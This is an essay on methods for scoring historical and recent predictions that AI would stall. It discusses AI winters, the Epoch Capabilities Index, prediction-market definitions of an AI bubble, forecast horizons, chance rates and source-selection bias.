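Warnings distort the count more than questions do, because people remember the ones that came true. If warnings count, the record is three hits out of four. The hits are Roger Schank, who told the 1984 panel that doomsday was coming, the collapse Drew McDermott imagined in 1984, and Patrick Winston's worry of 1982. The miss is James Hendler's 2008 editorial about avoiding another winter. Without warnings, only Schank's prediction remains, and the record is one out of one. It is better to count a statement only if the speaker thought the stall more likely than not. This rule excludes McDermott, who rejected his own scenario.

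A stall prediction concerns the whole field or its leading approach. This excludes Shannon's doubts about neural networks in 1963, the ALPAC committee's verdict on machine translation in 1966 and the remark about larger networks in *Perceptrons* in 1969. All three looked right ten years later, so counting such narrower predictions would add three hits from the 1960s alone, but it would also add misses from other periods. One is a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because nobody had found a product that customers wanted, which the State of AI Report (2026) calls its own worst recent miss.

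In 2022, "leading approach" could have meant deep learning in general or the narrower practice of training ever larger models to predict text. Marcus now prefers the narrower reading. Anyone counting hits should write down what the leading approach was in each period before looking at who predicted what.

Rodney Brooks's forecast that newspapers would soon announce the end of the deep learning era should not count as a stall prediction, because it was about press coverage rather than AI progress. Brooks marked it correct, so counting it would credit him with a hit during one of the fastest periods of progress in the field's history.

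### Sentences, essays and people

The *unit of count* is what counts as one prediction, which can be a sentence, an essay or a person's whole position. The choice of unit probably affects the hit rate more than any other rule, because a few sceptics write a great deal.

Suppose someone credits Dreyfus, Lighthill and Schank with one hit each, and counts as misses the roughly 26 claims by Marcus about an AI bubble that Goldblatt's tally marked as contradicted. The hit rate is then about 10 percent if every claim is counted (3 of 29), but 75 percent if each person is counted once (3 of 4). Both figures are arithmetically correct and come from the same evidence, but neither is a fair summary of the sceptics' record.

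Counting individual sentences as predictions can also misrepresent a writer who is weighing both sides. *Another AI Winter* says that researchers had been increasing their use of computing power at an unsustainable rate, and that this in some sense "almost guarantees slower progress in AI over the next few years". That sentence alone looks like a stall prediction, but the post as a whole does not predict a stall. It ends by giving a 10 percent chance that AI as a whole would clearly decline over about five years, a 40 percent chance that it clearly would not, and a 50 percent chance that the answer would be ambiguous.

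The most defensible unit to count is a separate claim by one person. Repeating a claim doesn't add to the count, but changing it or giving it a new date does. By this rule Marcus has at least three: the wall that deep learning "may well" have been approaching in 2018, the wall he claimed in 2022, and the financial collapse he expected in November 2026. This keeps one prolific newsletter from outweighing everyone else since 1961, but it takes more work than counting sentences, and two counters will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is new.

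### Near-certainties

Some predictions are so safe that getting them right shows nothing. In 2019, Jerome Pesenti said that the cost of the largest experiments could not keep rising tenfold every year, which was bound to come true. Counting that as a hit would give him one hit and one miss, rather than only the miss for predicting that nobody would pay for an experiment costing nine or ten figures.

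The same rule should apply to optimists. Someone who predicted every January that no AI winter would begin that year would have been wrong twice in seventy years, by the conventional dates. The State of AI Report makes this point about its own forecasts, most of which concern unlikely events. It says that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

Many outcomes look obvious afterwards, so anyone who excludes every prediction that now seems easy will exclude too many hits. Betting market or survey figures from the time are a better guide to how risky a prediction was than the scorer's memory. If there are none, two people could independently label each prediction safe or risky before anyone scores it.

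### Partial credit

Predictions are often only partly right. In 1984, Ron Ohlander predicted a shakeout among AI companies, which happened, but he also expected government funding to hold steady or grow, and it fell. Someone tallying predictions can count this as a miss, as half a hit, or as two predictions, one right and one wrong.

The State of AI Report counts a prediction as a partial hit if it gets the event right but the size wrong, gets the trend right but names the wrong company, or sets a threshold that events approached but didn't cross. A prediction that comes true after its deadline gets no credit. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The 2024 report marked this as a miss, although it later came true.

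How much a partial hit is worth then becomes part of the formula:

hit rate = (hits + w × partial hits) / all graded predictions

The hit rate depends on how much a partial hit counts. For the report's 69 graded forecasts, the rate is 48 percent if a partial hit counts as a miss, 57 percent if it counts as half a hit, and 67 percent if it counts as a full hit. The range is wider in some years. The ten forecasts made in 2025 included two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so that year's rate is 20, 45 or 70 percent under the same three weights.

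Readers can't always tell how much weight a hit rate gives to partial hits. In July 2026, the State of AI Report's scorecard gave a rate of 53 percent, or 66 percent "with partial credit", for the 59 forecasts its authors had graded. The second figure counts each partial hit as a full one. The authors' page on accuracy gave 59 percent for the same forecasts because it counted each partial hit as half.

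Even the number of full hits can be uncertain. In *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), the forecasting site Metaculus invited users to estimate how many of that year's predictions the report's authors would judge true. Metaculus settled the answer at three, but the authors' own table now shows four hits for 2021 and no partial hits. The authors say they never quietly revise a verdict, so perhaps someone at Metaculus read a borderline one more strictly.

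The best practice for stall predictions is to publish two hit rates, one that gives no credit to predictions that fall between a hit and a miss (w = 0) and one that gives them full credit (w = 1), so that readers can see the gap. Giving each of these predictions half a point produces a single rate, but there is no particular reason to think that Ohlander, for example, was exactly half right.

### Four tests of a stall

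After deciding which predictions to include, anyone counting hits still needs a way to tell whether AI stalled. The main options are funding, AI companies' revenues and share prices, the measured capability of AI systems, and researchers' judgment.

Predictions about funding are easy to check because people already keep the figures. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least 50 percent in annual global investment in AI, and gives a 5 percent chance of one by 2030. But investment can collapse while a technology does well. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, investors lost fortunes and hundreds of internet companies closed, yet people used the internet more every year. A similar fall in AI investment would prove the investors' critics right, but it would be weak evidence that the technology had stopped improving.

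Share prices react within hours, but they also react to interest rates, tariffs and wars. Revenue is steadier and harder to dispute, since it shows what customers are willing to pay. But it can stay high for some time after investors lose confidence in an industry, so it may be slow to show a downturn.

Measured capability is closest to what the technical sceptics were talking about. Piekniewski, for example, said that larger networks would not give better results, which could be checked by testing larger networks. Nobody has comparable measurements for the 1960s or 1970s, so this test works only for recent predictions.

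That leaves researchers' judgment as the main evidence about progress in the earlier period. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that by the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before. But researchers disagree, and the sceptics are often researchers themselves, which weakens this test. One person could easily satisfy it. For example, Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, listed two questions alongside its *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief* about whether any one of a group of AI researchers would claim that an AI winter had arrived. In September 2024 users put the chance at 42 percent before 2028 and 65 percent before 2030.

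That is higher than the 5 percent chance given to investment halving by 2030. Different people made the two estimates at different times, so some of the gap is ordinary disagreement, but most of it is probably due to the tests. The first is much easier to meet because it requires only that one researcher say winter has come, while the second requires half the world's AI investment to disappear.

The fairest test of a prediction is one that measures what the person predicted. Schank was talking about money and customers, so the test for him is funding. Marcus's 2022 essay was about what deep learning could do, so it calls for a measure of capability, while his November 2026 warning was about company finances. Whoever scores the predictions has to choose the tests before looking at the results, because a prediction that can succeed on any of four tests has four chances of being right.

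### Historians' dates for the first winter

Historians disagree about when the first AI winter took place, and one denies that it happened. The conventional dates are 1974 to 1980. But Muehlhauser found that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook covers the years from 1966 to 1973 under the heading "A dose of reality". Nils Nilsson uses the word "boomtimes" for the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985, which includes most of the conventional winter.

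These writers were looking at different things. Russell and Norvig's dates follow a series of setbacks, from the end of American funding for machine translation to the Lighthill report. Nilsson agrees that basic research had difficulties in the 1970s, but he thinks the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. Individual memories don't settle the disagreement either. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he arrived as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he found that the methods that worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

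The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, when the winter should have been at its worst.

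Haigh argues that funding fell in the places people remember. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Its later cuts hurt a handful of famous laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The field kept growing elsewhere. Haigh also doubts that Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory could have caused an international collapse.

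Some of the best-known early sceptics were right or wrong depending on which dates are used. In the table, a prediction counts as a hit if the whole field stalled within ten years of the prediction being made.

| Prediction | Conventional dates (1974–1980) | Russell and Norvig (1966–1973) | Nilsson (boom, 1975–1985) | Haigh (no first winter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Hit | Hit | Miss | Miss |
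| Lighthill, 1973 | Hit | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Schank, 1984 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |

Dreyfus is right if the trouble began in 1966 or 1974. He is wrong by Nilsson's account, in which funding held up overall, and also by Haigh's. Lighthill does worse. By Russell and Norvig's dates, his report came at the end of the bad period, so he accurately described a slump that was already over. By Nilsson's, it came two years before a boom. Schank's prediction still counts as a hit because nobody disputes that a downturn began in the late 1980s. All three men were right by the conventional dates, but only Schank was right by Haigh's.

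Haigh's figures are the best available evidence on the size of the field, and they make a general loss of interest unlikely. But they measure membership, and a field can gain members while making slow progress. Haigh also writes that the methods of the period conspicuously failed to deliver what their inventors had promised. Dreyfus was writing about progress, so his prediction should still count as a hit even if Haigh is right about membership. The case for counting Lighthill's prediction as a hit is weaker, because the practical expert systems that drove the next boom were already being developed.

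Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts words in a large collection of books. Mentions of artificial intelligence levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most accounts treat as a golden age, then grew steadily through the 1970s. Word counts therefore seem to be an unreliable test, since they would place the AI winter in the mid-1960s.

The end of the second winter is uncertain too. The conventional date is 1993, but Haigh, in his next column for Communications of the ACM, describes a slump lasting two decades. A 1995 prediction that the slump would last another ten years would be a miss by the conventional date and a hit by Haigh's account.

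### What a stall would look like on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful yardstick for predictions about the present boom. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term trends because its score can barely rise once models get almost everything right. Combining many tests of different difficulty avoids this problem.

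The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index based only on mathematics problems:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Epoch's software finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so a model gets a higher ability estimate for solving hard problems than for solving the same number of easy ones.

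The scores are in arbitrary units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it rises by 20 points, the gap between those two models, about every 17 months. On 11 November 2026 Epoch's newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, up from 169.

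It seems reasonable to call a slowdown a stall if the pace falls by half, which here would mean a gain of less than seven points in a year. By that rule, AI will have stalled if no model has reached 181 by November 2027.

This simple rule has two faults. The first is that it starts counting from an unusually good model. The record of 174 is about seven points above a line that starts with the first reasoning model in September 2024 and climbs by 14 points a year. If progress returned to that line, the best score in November 2027 would be about 181, right at the threshold, so the field could be exactly on its long-term trend and still seem close to a stall.

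The twelve-month rule's other fault shows up when it is applied to the past. GPT-4 scored 126.2 when it came out in March 2023. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored 126.5. Under the rule, AI stalled in the year after GPT-4, and anyone who had predicted this in March 2023 scored a hit. Hardly anyone describes that year as a stall. GPT-4 was a very large step, about 13 points above a version of its predecessor that OpenAI released in June 2023, and competitors needed a year to catch up.

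Measuring over two years largely removes both problems. Between March 2023 and March 2025 the record rose by more than 16 points, so there was no stall. Starting from November 2026, a gain of less than 14 points in two years would count as a stall, so the best score would have to be below 188 in November 2028. The long-term trend line would have reached about 195 by then, so a return to trend would not count as a stall. Progress would have stopped altogether only if the record stayed within the margin of error. Epoch gives a range for each score, which is about six points wide for the leading models of mid-2026. The normal gain in three months is smaller than that, so three months without a gain is not evidence that progress has stopped.

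The baseline is slightly uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier analysis of the same index, estimated that progress sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to 15. The later analysis separated the models by type and found 6 points a year for those that don't reason at length. A return to the old pace would therefore count as a stall if that pace was 6 points a year, but would narrowly fail to count if it was 8.

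The figures for models without reasoning also help assess Marcus's defence of his 2022 essay, which is that he was writing only about making language models larger. Models without reasoning improved much more slowly than the reasoning models that followed, but they kept improving, from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to almost 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Even on his narrow reading, these figures show little sign of a wall, though changes other than size also helped those models.

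Someone counting hits more carefully could test for a change of pace the way Epoch AI tested for an acceleration in April 2026. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early scores and compared their errors in predicting later scores six months ahead. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

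Their method would need changes to detect a slowdown. Five of the eight curves can only bend upwards or stay straight, because the researchers were looking for an acceleration. A fair test for a stall would include curves that flatten out.

They also warn that the three measures which sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies have concentrated on these subjects because they are easy to train on, since a computer can check the answers. Progress in writing or legal judgment might slow without affecting these scores much. A sceptic who predicted a stall in those areas could fairly object to being marked wrong based on the index.

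### Questions with terms fixed in advance

It is best to agree on what counts as a stall before anyone knows whether one will happen. Several groups have done this, mostly in questions on prediction markets. Their definitions differ so much that the same events could settle one question as yes and another as no.

Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* requires a fund that holds the seven largest American technology companies to fall by at least 35 percent within ten trading days. The answer was no for the end of 2025 and for the end of March 2026. In May 2026 users gave it a 20 percent chance of happening by the end of the year. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* requires only a 20 percent fall in the same companies' shares over three months, and users gave that a 25 percent chance in March. A 25 percent fall over three months would therefore count as a pop under the second question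 but not the first. A slower crash could also ruin investors without meeting the ten-day test, since technology shares took more than two years to reach the bottom after their peak in 2000.

Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires both a fall in share prices or venture funding and at least three major financial news outlets calling it an AI crash or something similar. Users put the chance at 39 percent in April 2026. The press requirement is a sensible way to exclude general recessions, but it makes the outcome depend partly on how editors describe the fall.

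Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* sets out the terms of a real-money market on which people had traded $2.9 million. At least three of six events must happen within 90 days:

- shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, close 50 percent below their highest price
- a fund of semiconductor companies closes 40 percent below its highest price
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy
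- another company acquires OpenAI
- the price of renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips stays at or below a dollar for five days
- shares in any one of five large hardware suppliers close 50 percent below their highest price

Requiring three events prevents a single freak result from deciding the market, but some of the six are doubtful signs of a downturn. A rival could buy OpenAI at a very high price because business was good, and an old chip gets cheaper to rent when better ones arrive. The three share-price conditions also overlap heavily, since shares in Nvidia and its suppliers tend to fall together. One bad quarter for chipmakers could satisfy all three while AI models kept improving.

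Questions about an AI winter in the wider sense are rarer. In June 2018, a few weeks after Piekniewski announced that winter was on its way, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018) asked Metaculus users to forecast a number for the end of 2021 instead of a yes or no. The index came out at −0.5, and the 79 forecasters had together predicted −0.632. An index like this avoids arguments over borderline cases while the question is open, but anyone who later uses it to score a stall prediction still has to choose a cut-off.

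Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* is one of the few questions about an AI stall that test capability. It requires an apparent pause in AI capabilities of at least 12 months, which people must have caused deliberately through laws, agreements between companies or sabotage. Users gave this a 24 percent chance. If governments halted AI development next year, every open prediction of a stall would come true, including those of critics who had said that the technology would run out of ideas. Anyone scoring these predictions should decide now whether a hit requires the right cause as well as the right result, as it clearly does for a claim about the limits of a technique.

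The most detailed example is a private bet. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set out terms in 2025 for a crash by the end of 2026. This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus. Remmelt, who campaigns against AI companies, would receive $25,000 if there was a crash and pay $5,000 if there was not. A crash meant that at least two of three things happened:

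- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

At these odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of a crash is more than one in six. Remmelt put the chance at about a quarter, which gave him an expected profit of $2,500. The trader put it at about 4 percent, for an expected profit of $3,800. Both could therefore accept the bet even though neither thought a crash by 2026 was likely. If a stall prediction must be something the speaker considers more likely than not, Remmelt's side of the bet doesn't count as one, even though he was prepared to lose $5,000 on it.

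Remmelt had wanted to use investment instead of revenue. He and the trader discussed the number of venture capital deals, Anthropic's valuation and the share of AI companies in a well-known start-up programme, and found problems with each. The trader did not want interest rates or tariffs to decide the result. Remmelt worried that Anthropic's executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless forced to, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a slump. They settled on revenue as a compromise, even though Remmelt thought investors were more likely to leave than customers.

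He lowered his estimate to one in eight after seeing how fast sales were growing, and then expected to lose money on the bet. By early 2026 he could no longer win. A commenter on Remmelt and Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, about eight times the threshold. Both companies had also passed their full-year 2026 thresholds within the first two months, and Nvidia alone could not meet two conditions out of three. The trader agreed, asked for his money and offered to make a similar bet again.

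Remmelt's lost bet is an unusually clear miss, because its terms were precise enough to settle it ten months before the deadline. The miss covers only the prediction that revenue would fall by 2026. His own view was that a crash was likely by 2029 and would probably start with investors, and that prediction is still open.

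## How long a prediction is given to come true

Remmelt's bet had a deadline, so nobody could argue about when to settle it. Most predictions that AI will stall don't, so anyone counting how many came true has to choose a deadline for them.

In May 2018, Piekniewski predicted an AI winter without saying when it would come. If a prediction is given five years to come true, his became a miss in May 2023. If it is given ten, his stays open until May 2028. With no time limit, a winter in 2060 would still make it a hit. He also wrote that he had no idea how deep the winter would be, so even a mild downturn decades from now could count as a hit.

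A short horizon turns early warnings into misses. Schank's 1984 warning would count as wrong with a two-year horizon, because the market for AI computers collapsed three years later. Dreyfus wrote nine years before the usual start date for the first AI winter, so he is wrong with a five-year horizon and right with a ten-year one.

Some predictions mention a length of time without setting a deadline. In *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, Fournier-Viger writes that a leading researcher told him at a 2018 conference that many companies saw no return on their AI projects and that a winter could come "as early as in the next 6 months". That phrase gives only the earliest date, so the researcher was not wrong when the six months had passed. Fournier-Viger himself thought a winter, perhaps a soft one, could happen "in the next few years". "Few" might mean three or seven, and both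 have now passed.

The horizon matters even more when a critic repeats the prediction. Econlib's *99 lead balloons* imagines that the economist Tyler Cowen predicts once a month, for 99 months, that an asset price bubble will burst. If it bursts in month 100, he was right once and wrong 98 times with a one-month horizon, right 12 times with a one-year horizon, and right every time with a 99-month horizon.

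Treating the 99 posts as one claim avoids these odd totals, but the scorer then has to decide when the prediction period starts. If the period is five years, Cowen is wrong if it starts at the first post and right if it starts at the last. It should start at the first, because otherwise critics could extend the deadline indefinitely by repeating the prediction. This rule matters for Zitron, since The Argument links to six occasions on which he said the AI bubble was about to burst.

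### How often a random guess would be right

A long horizon makes it easier to be right by luck. The *chance rate* measures how much easier. It is the hit rate of someone who predicts a stall in a randomly chosen year:

chance rate = start years followed by a stall within *h* years / all start years from 1960 to 2026 − *h*

The figures below are this reference's own illustration and use the conventional start dates for the stalls, 1974 and 1987. If a prediction has ten years to come true, it succeeds if it was made between 1964 and 1973 or between 1977 and 1986. Those are 20 of the 57 years from 1960 to 2016, or 35 percent. The count stops at 2016 because later predictions have not yet had their full ten years.

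| Horizon | Start years that can be judged | Followed by a stall | Chance rate | Chance rate without the 1974 stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 66 | 2 | 3% | 2% |
| 5 years | 62 | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| 10 years | 57 | 20 | 35% | 18% |
| 20 years | 47 | 27 | 57% | 43% |

A hit rate is evidence of skill only if it beats the chance rate for predictions with the same horizon. A hit rate of 35 percent would be far better than guessing for one-year predictions, but it is no better than guessing for ten-year predictions.

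The last column leaves out the first winter, for readers who accept Haigh's argument that it never happened. This halves the chance that a random prediction comes true within ten years, so each remaining hit is more impressive, but there are fewer hits. Dreyfus, Lighthill and Schank were all right within ten years by the conventional dates, and three random guesses would all be right only about 4 percent of the time. Without the first winter, only Schank was right, and at least one of three random guesses would be right about 44 percent of the time. Even the 4 percent figure overstates the evidence for the sceptics' skill, because people remember these three largely for having been right.

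The calculation also assumes that critics speak up equally often in every year, though a boom gives them far more to criticise. Every start year from 1980 to 1986 was followed by a stall within ten years, and every one from 1982 within five. Anyone who predicted a collapse at the 1984 meeting would have been right, so Schank's being right is little evidence that he could time one. He deserves credit for expecting a collapse at all when most of the panel did not. By the usual dating, no stall has begun since 1987, so no critic since then could have been right, however good their judgment.

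Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using some 28,000 predictions by experts. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

For AI, "more of the same" means predicting that no stall will begin. On the dates used here, that rule has been right 97 percent of the time over one year, 84 percent over five, 65 percent over ten and 43 percent over twenty. A critic whose five-year stall predictions came true 40 percent of the time would be right less often than this rule, but the critic's next prediction would still be worth taking seriously, because a five-year stall prediction made at random comes true only 16 percent of the time.

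### Doubts that look right at first

Waiting longer gives a predicted stall more chances to arrive, but it also gives people more chances to disprove a claim that some method will never work.

Whether a prediction counts as right can depend on when it is scored. The clearest example is Minsky and Papert's 1969 remark that extending neural networks to more layers would be sterile. A scorer would have marked it right in 1979, doubtful in 1989 and plainly wrong in 2019.

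Many sceptics predicted both a slowdown and limits on what programs could do, and no single horizon is fair for judging both kinds of claim. After ten years, Dreyfus looked right about the slowdown and about the limits of chess programs, but after fifty he was right only about the slowdown. A scorer who wants to flatter Dreyfus can judge the slowdown late and the chess claim early, so it is best to fix a horizon for each kind of claim before scoring.

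### Predictions that are still open

The horizon also determines which predictions a scorer can judge. In December 2026, a scorer using a ten-year horizon can judge only predictions made by December 2016, before the run of stall predictions that began in late 2017. A five-year horizon moves the cutoff to December 2021, which still excludes Marcus's essay of March 2022 and all later predictions.

The table applies three horizons to Piekniewski's prediction and to three others made between 2022 and 2025. Two of those three are Zitron's: his statement in the summer of 2024, quoted in The Argument, that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and his August 2025 essay on how the bubble would burst.

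| Prediction | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski, May 2018: winter is on its way | Miss | Miss | Open until 2028 |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Miss | Open until 2027 | Open until 2032 |
| Zitron, summer 2024: generative AI is peaking | Miss | Open until 2029 | Open until 2034 |
| Zitron, August 2025: the bubble will burst | Open until 2027 | Open until 2030 | Open until 2035 |

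Leaving out predictions that are still open gives a hit rate based almost entirely on older ones. That rate could mislead if recent predictions are likely to succeed more or less often than old ones, and nobody knows whether they are. Leaving them out also discards most of the evidence from booms, when people make far more of these predictions. Nearly all of Huxiu's 58 bubble warnings from 2025 and 2026 would be excluded, for example.

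Scoring open predictions as misses is worse. It would count Zitron's August 2025 essay as a miss after 16 months, and a prediction published yesterday as a miss today. The sceptics' hit rate would fall whenever many of them made predictions around the same time, even if those predictions later came true.

Every prediction of a stall is "so far wrong" until the stall begins. Schank's was so far wrong for three years and Dreyfus's for nine. The label is accurate for a single prediction, but it counts as a miss when someone adds up the verdicts.

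A better method is to report each horizon separately and count only the predictions old enough to judge. Of the four predictions in the table, three can be judged at two years and one at five, and none came true at either horizon. None can be judged at ten years. Of the 65 start years since 1960 that can be judged over two years, only 4 (about 6 percent) were followed by a stall. Three random guesses would therefore all miss about 83 percent of the time, so the three misses at two years are hardly evidence that these critics are worse than chance.

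Some open predictions will soon be due. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) includes a forecast that the AI bubble would deflate or pop during the year, and describes a crash as "highly likely", if not guaranteed. The forecast is unresolved as of 5 December, but can be scored on 1 January. Scorers could still disagree about the result, because "deflate" could describe anything from a bad month for technology shares to a collapse.

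### From dates to conditions

Critics can avoid deadlines by predicting what will happen without saying when. In a passage Luu found, Zitron stood by his earlier prediction but wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that it was more useful to set out what the bubble popping would involve. Luu noticed that Zitron made relatively fewer dated statements after that, and many more that could not be disproved. Luu wonders whether Zitron was reacting to having been wrong so often.

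That is a guess about motive. A more generous explanation is that bubbles are hard to time. Piekniewski and Fournier-Viger both compared predicting an AI winter to predicting the stock market, and neither had a series of wrong dates to hide.

Conditions can also make a prediction clearer. In August 2025 Zitron listed events that he thought would end the boom. Growth at Nvidia would slow, and venture capital would begin to run out. Meta, Google, Amazon or Microsoft would stop its heavy spending and admit that it had built enough. Either OpenAI or Anthropic would have to collapse. Outsiders can check most of these events, but they can't check whether a "winter" has arrived. Without a date, though, a list of conditions can be confirmed but never proved wrong. If OpenAI is still in business in 2035, Zitron can say that its collapse has yet to come.

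He has not given up dates completely. In the same essay he tried to describe what could happen in the next 18 months, and cited the venture capitalist Jon Sakoda, who thought that investors would run out of money in six quarters if they kept spending at the current pace. Zitron took this to mean February 2027. *The Ways The AI Bubble Might Burst*, from December 2025, said that the burst "could be weeks or months or another year". He gave his gut instinct about 2026 the following month. A scorer could treat "another year" as a deadline that expires this month, but Zitron could fairly reply that he had only said "could".

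The change affects any count of his record. Luu left out Zitron's claim that progress towards human-level AI will never happen, because it could never be proved right. He also left out a prediction that a company would have to start selling subscriptions. Zitron had implied this would happen soon, so the prediction was arguably wrong, but he could always say it was still to come. A critic who stops giving dates therefore stops adding misses, and his hit rate stays the same however long the boom lasts.

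### "Early, not wrong"

When a predicted stall doesn't happen, supporters often say that the critic was early, not wrong. Sometimes this is reasonable. Few people would call Dreyfus wrong about the methods of the 1960s just because the funding lasted nine more years. An investor can also be right that a company is overpriced without knowing when other investors will agree. The writer at The Argument, who is very critical of Zitron, concedes that in 2024 she too found it plausible that AI was a bubble.

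The defence works only if the critic's reasons, as well as the conclusion, still hold after the delay. The Argument compared Zitron's articles of March 2024 and April 2026 and found that his reasons had changed. In 2024 he quoted companies that said AI had no effect on their revenue, and he argued that the tools would have to get much better before they paid for themselves. The tools did get much better, and The Argument puts the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-4 at about a thousandth of what it was when GPT-4 came out. By 2026 Zitron was relying much more on accusations of fraud. If the market crashed next year because an AI company had faked its accounts, he would deserve credit for his 2026 articles, but the crash would not show that he had been right in 2024 about what the technology could do.

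The defence that a prediction was early is stronger for crashes than for claims about what models can do, because prices can fall back. "Early" is a fair description if the price falls below where it stood when the critic called it overpriced. But if a share triples after that day and then loses half its value, it still costs one and a half times what it did then, so anyone who sold on the critic's advice lost out despite the crash.

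A prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong. Luu imagines someone defending Zitron's remark about Meta by saying that the company is dying but "just hasn't died yet". He compares Zitron with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* in 1968. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. When asked about this later, he admitted he would have lost but said England was having all kinds of problems. In 2015 he said his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing then.

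Optimists use the same excuse. Luu notes that failed futurists can say some of what they predicted did happen and merely took two to twenty times as long. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted unlimited human lifespans by 2011. Anyone who allows unlimited extra time for Zitron's predictions has to allow it for Kurzweil's.

### Choosing a horizon

Research on forecasting offers limited help with undated predictions, because the best-known study did not allow them. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock asked each expert to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The three ranges covered every possibility, so one of them had to be right. Tetlock then followed the results for almost twenty years. This is an excellent way to collect new forecasts, but it cannot be applied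 to undated predictions that have already been made, such as Piekniewski's.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of specialists which questions their field should work on first. Of 32 people invited, 15 took part and 12 rated the resulting list. They rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, including those still partly unresolved, as the most important question, with an average of 4.62 out of 5. The researchers also asked whether near-term progress could be used to test a long-term forecast before its date arrives, and left the question open.

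They cite a suggestion by Tetlock and Dan Gardner that political forecasts have a limit of roughly five years. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes Geoffrey Hinton refusing to say anything about AI beyond five years, because he doubted that anyone could see much further. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was a good guide for nearly fifty years. Five years is therefore a reasonable default for an undated stall prediction, though it is not a natural limit on what people can foresee.

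A claim that progress has already stopped needs less time, and two years is enough to test it. With a five-year horizon, Marcus's 2022 essay would count as correct if AI stopped improving in February 2027, even though the models had improved enormously for almost five years after the essay appeared. Readers who trusted it in 2022 would not feel well served. If an author gives a date, the scorer should use that date, even if it later seems foolish.

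Forecasters could make their predictions easier to score by giving a probability for each of several dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, did something like this for human-level AI in a forecast that Shakirov reproduces. He spread his probability over many years, with 2025 as the most likely and 2028 as the average. A sceptic could do the same for a stall, and a scorer could then check the forecast after two, five and ten years without guessing what "soon" meant. The probabilities would also show how much the sceptic claimed to know beyond the chance rate, which is 16 percent for a stall within five years and 35 percent within ten.

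## How the choice of sources changes the rate

Scoring can cover only the predictions that somebody has found, and nobody finds them all. If predictions that came true are easier to find than those that failed, the hit rate will be too high, even if the scoring is careful.

Suppose critics have made 100 stall predictions and 20 were hits, a true rate of 20 percent. Someone who searches histories of AI might find 60 percent of the hits, because historians like to retell a warning that came true, but only 20 percent of the misses. They would count 12 hits and 16 misses, a rate of 43 percent. Someone who relies on lists that people compiled to mock the critics might find 20 percent of the hits and 60 percent of the misses. They would count 4 hits and 48 misses, a rate of 8 percent.

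Both searchers could score every item correctly and still disagree this much. Searching longer in the same places wouldn't help, because ten times as many predictions with the same bias would give the same two rates. The size of the error depends only on how much easier one kind is to find:

observed odds = true odds × (share of hits found / share of misses found)

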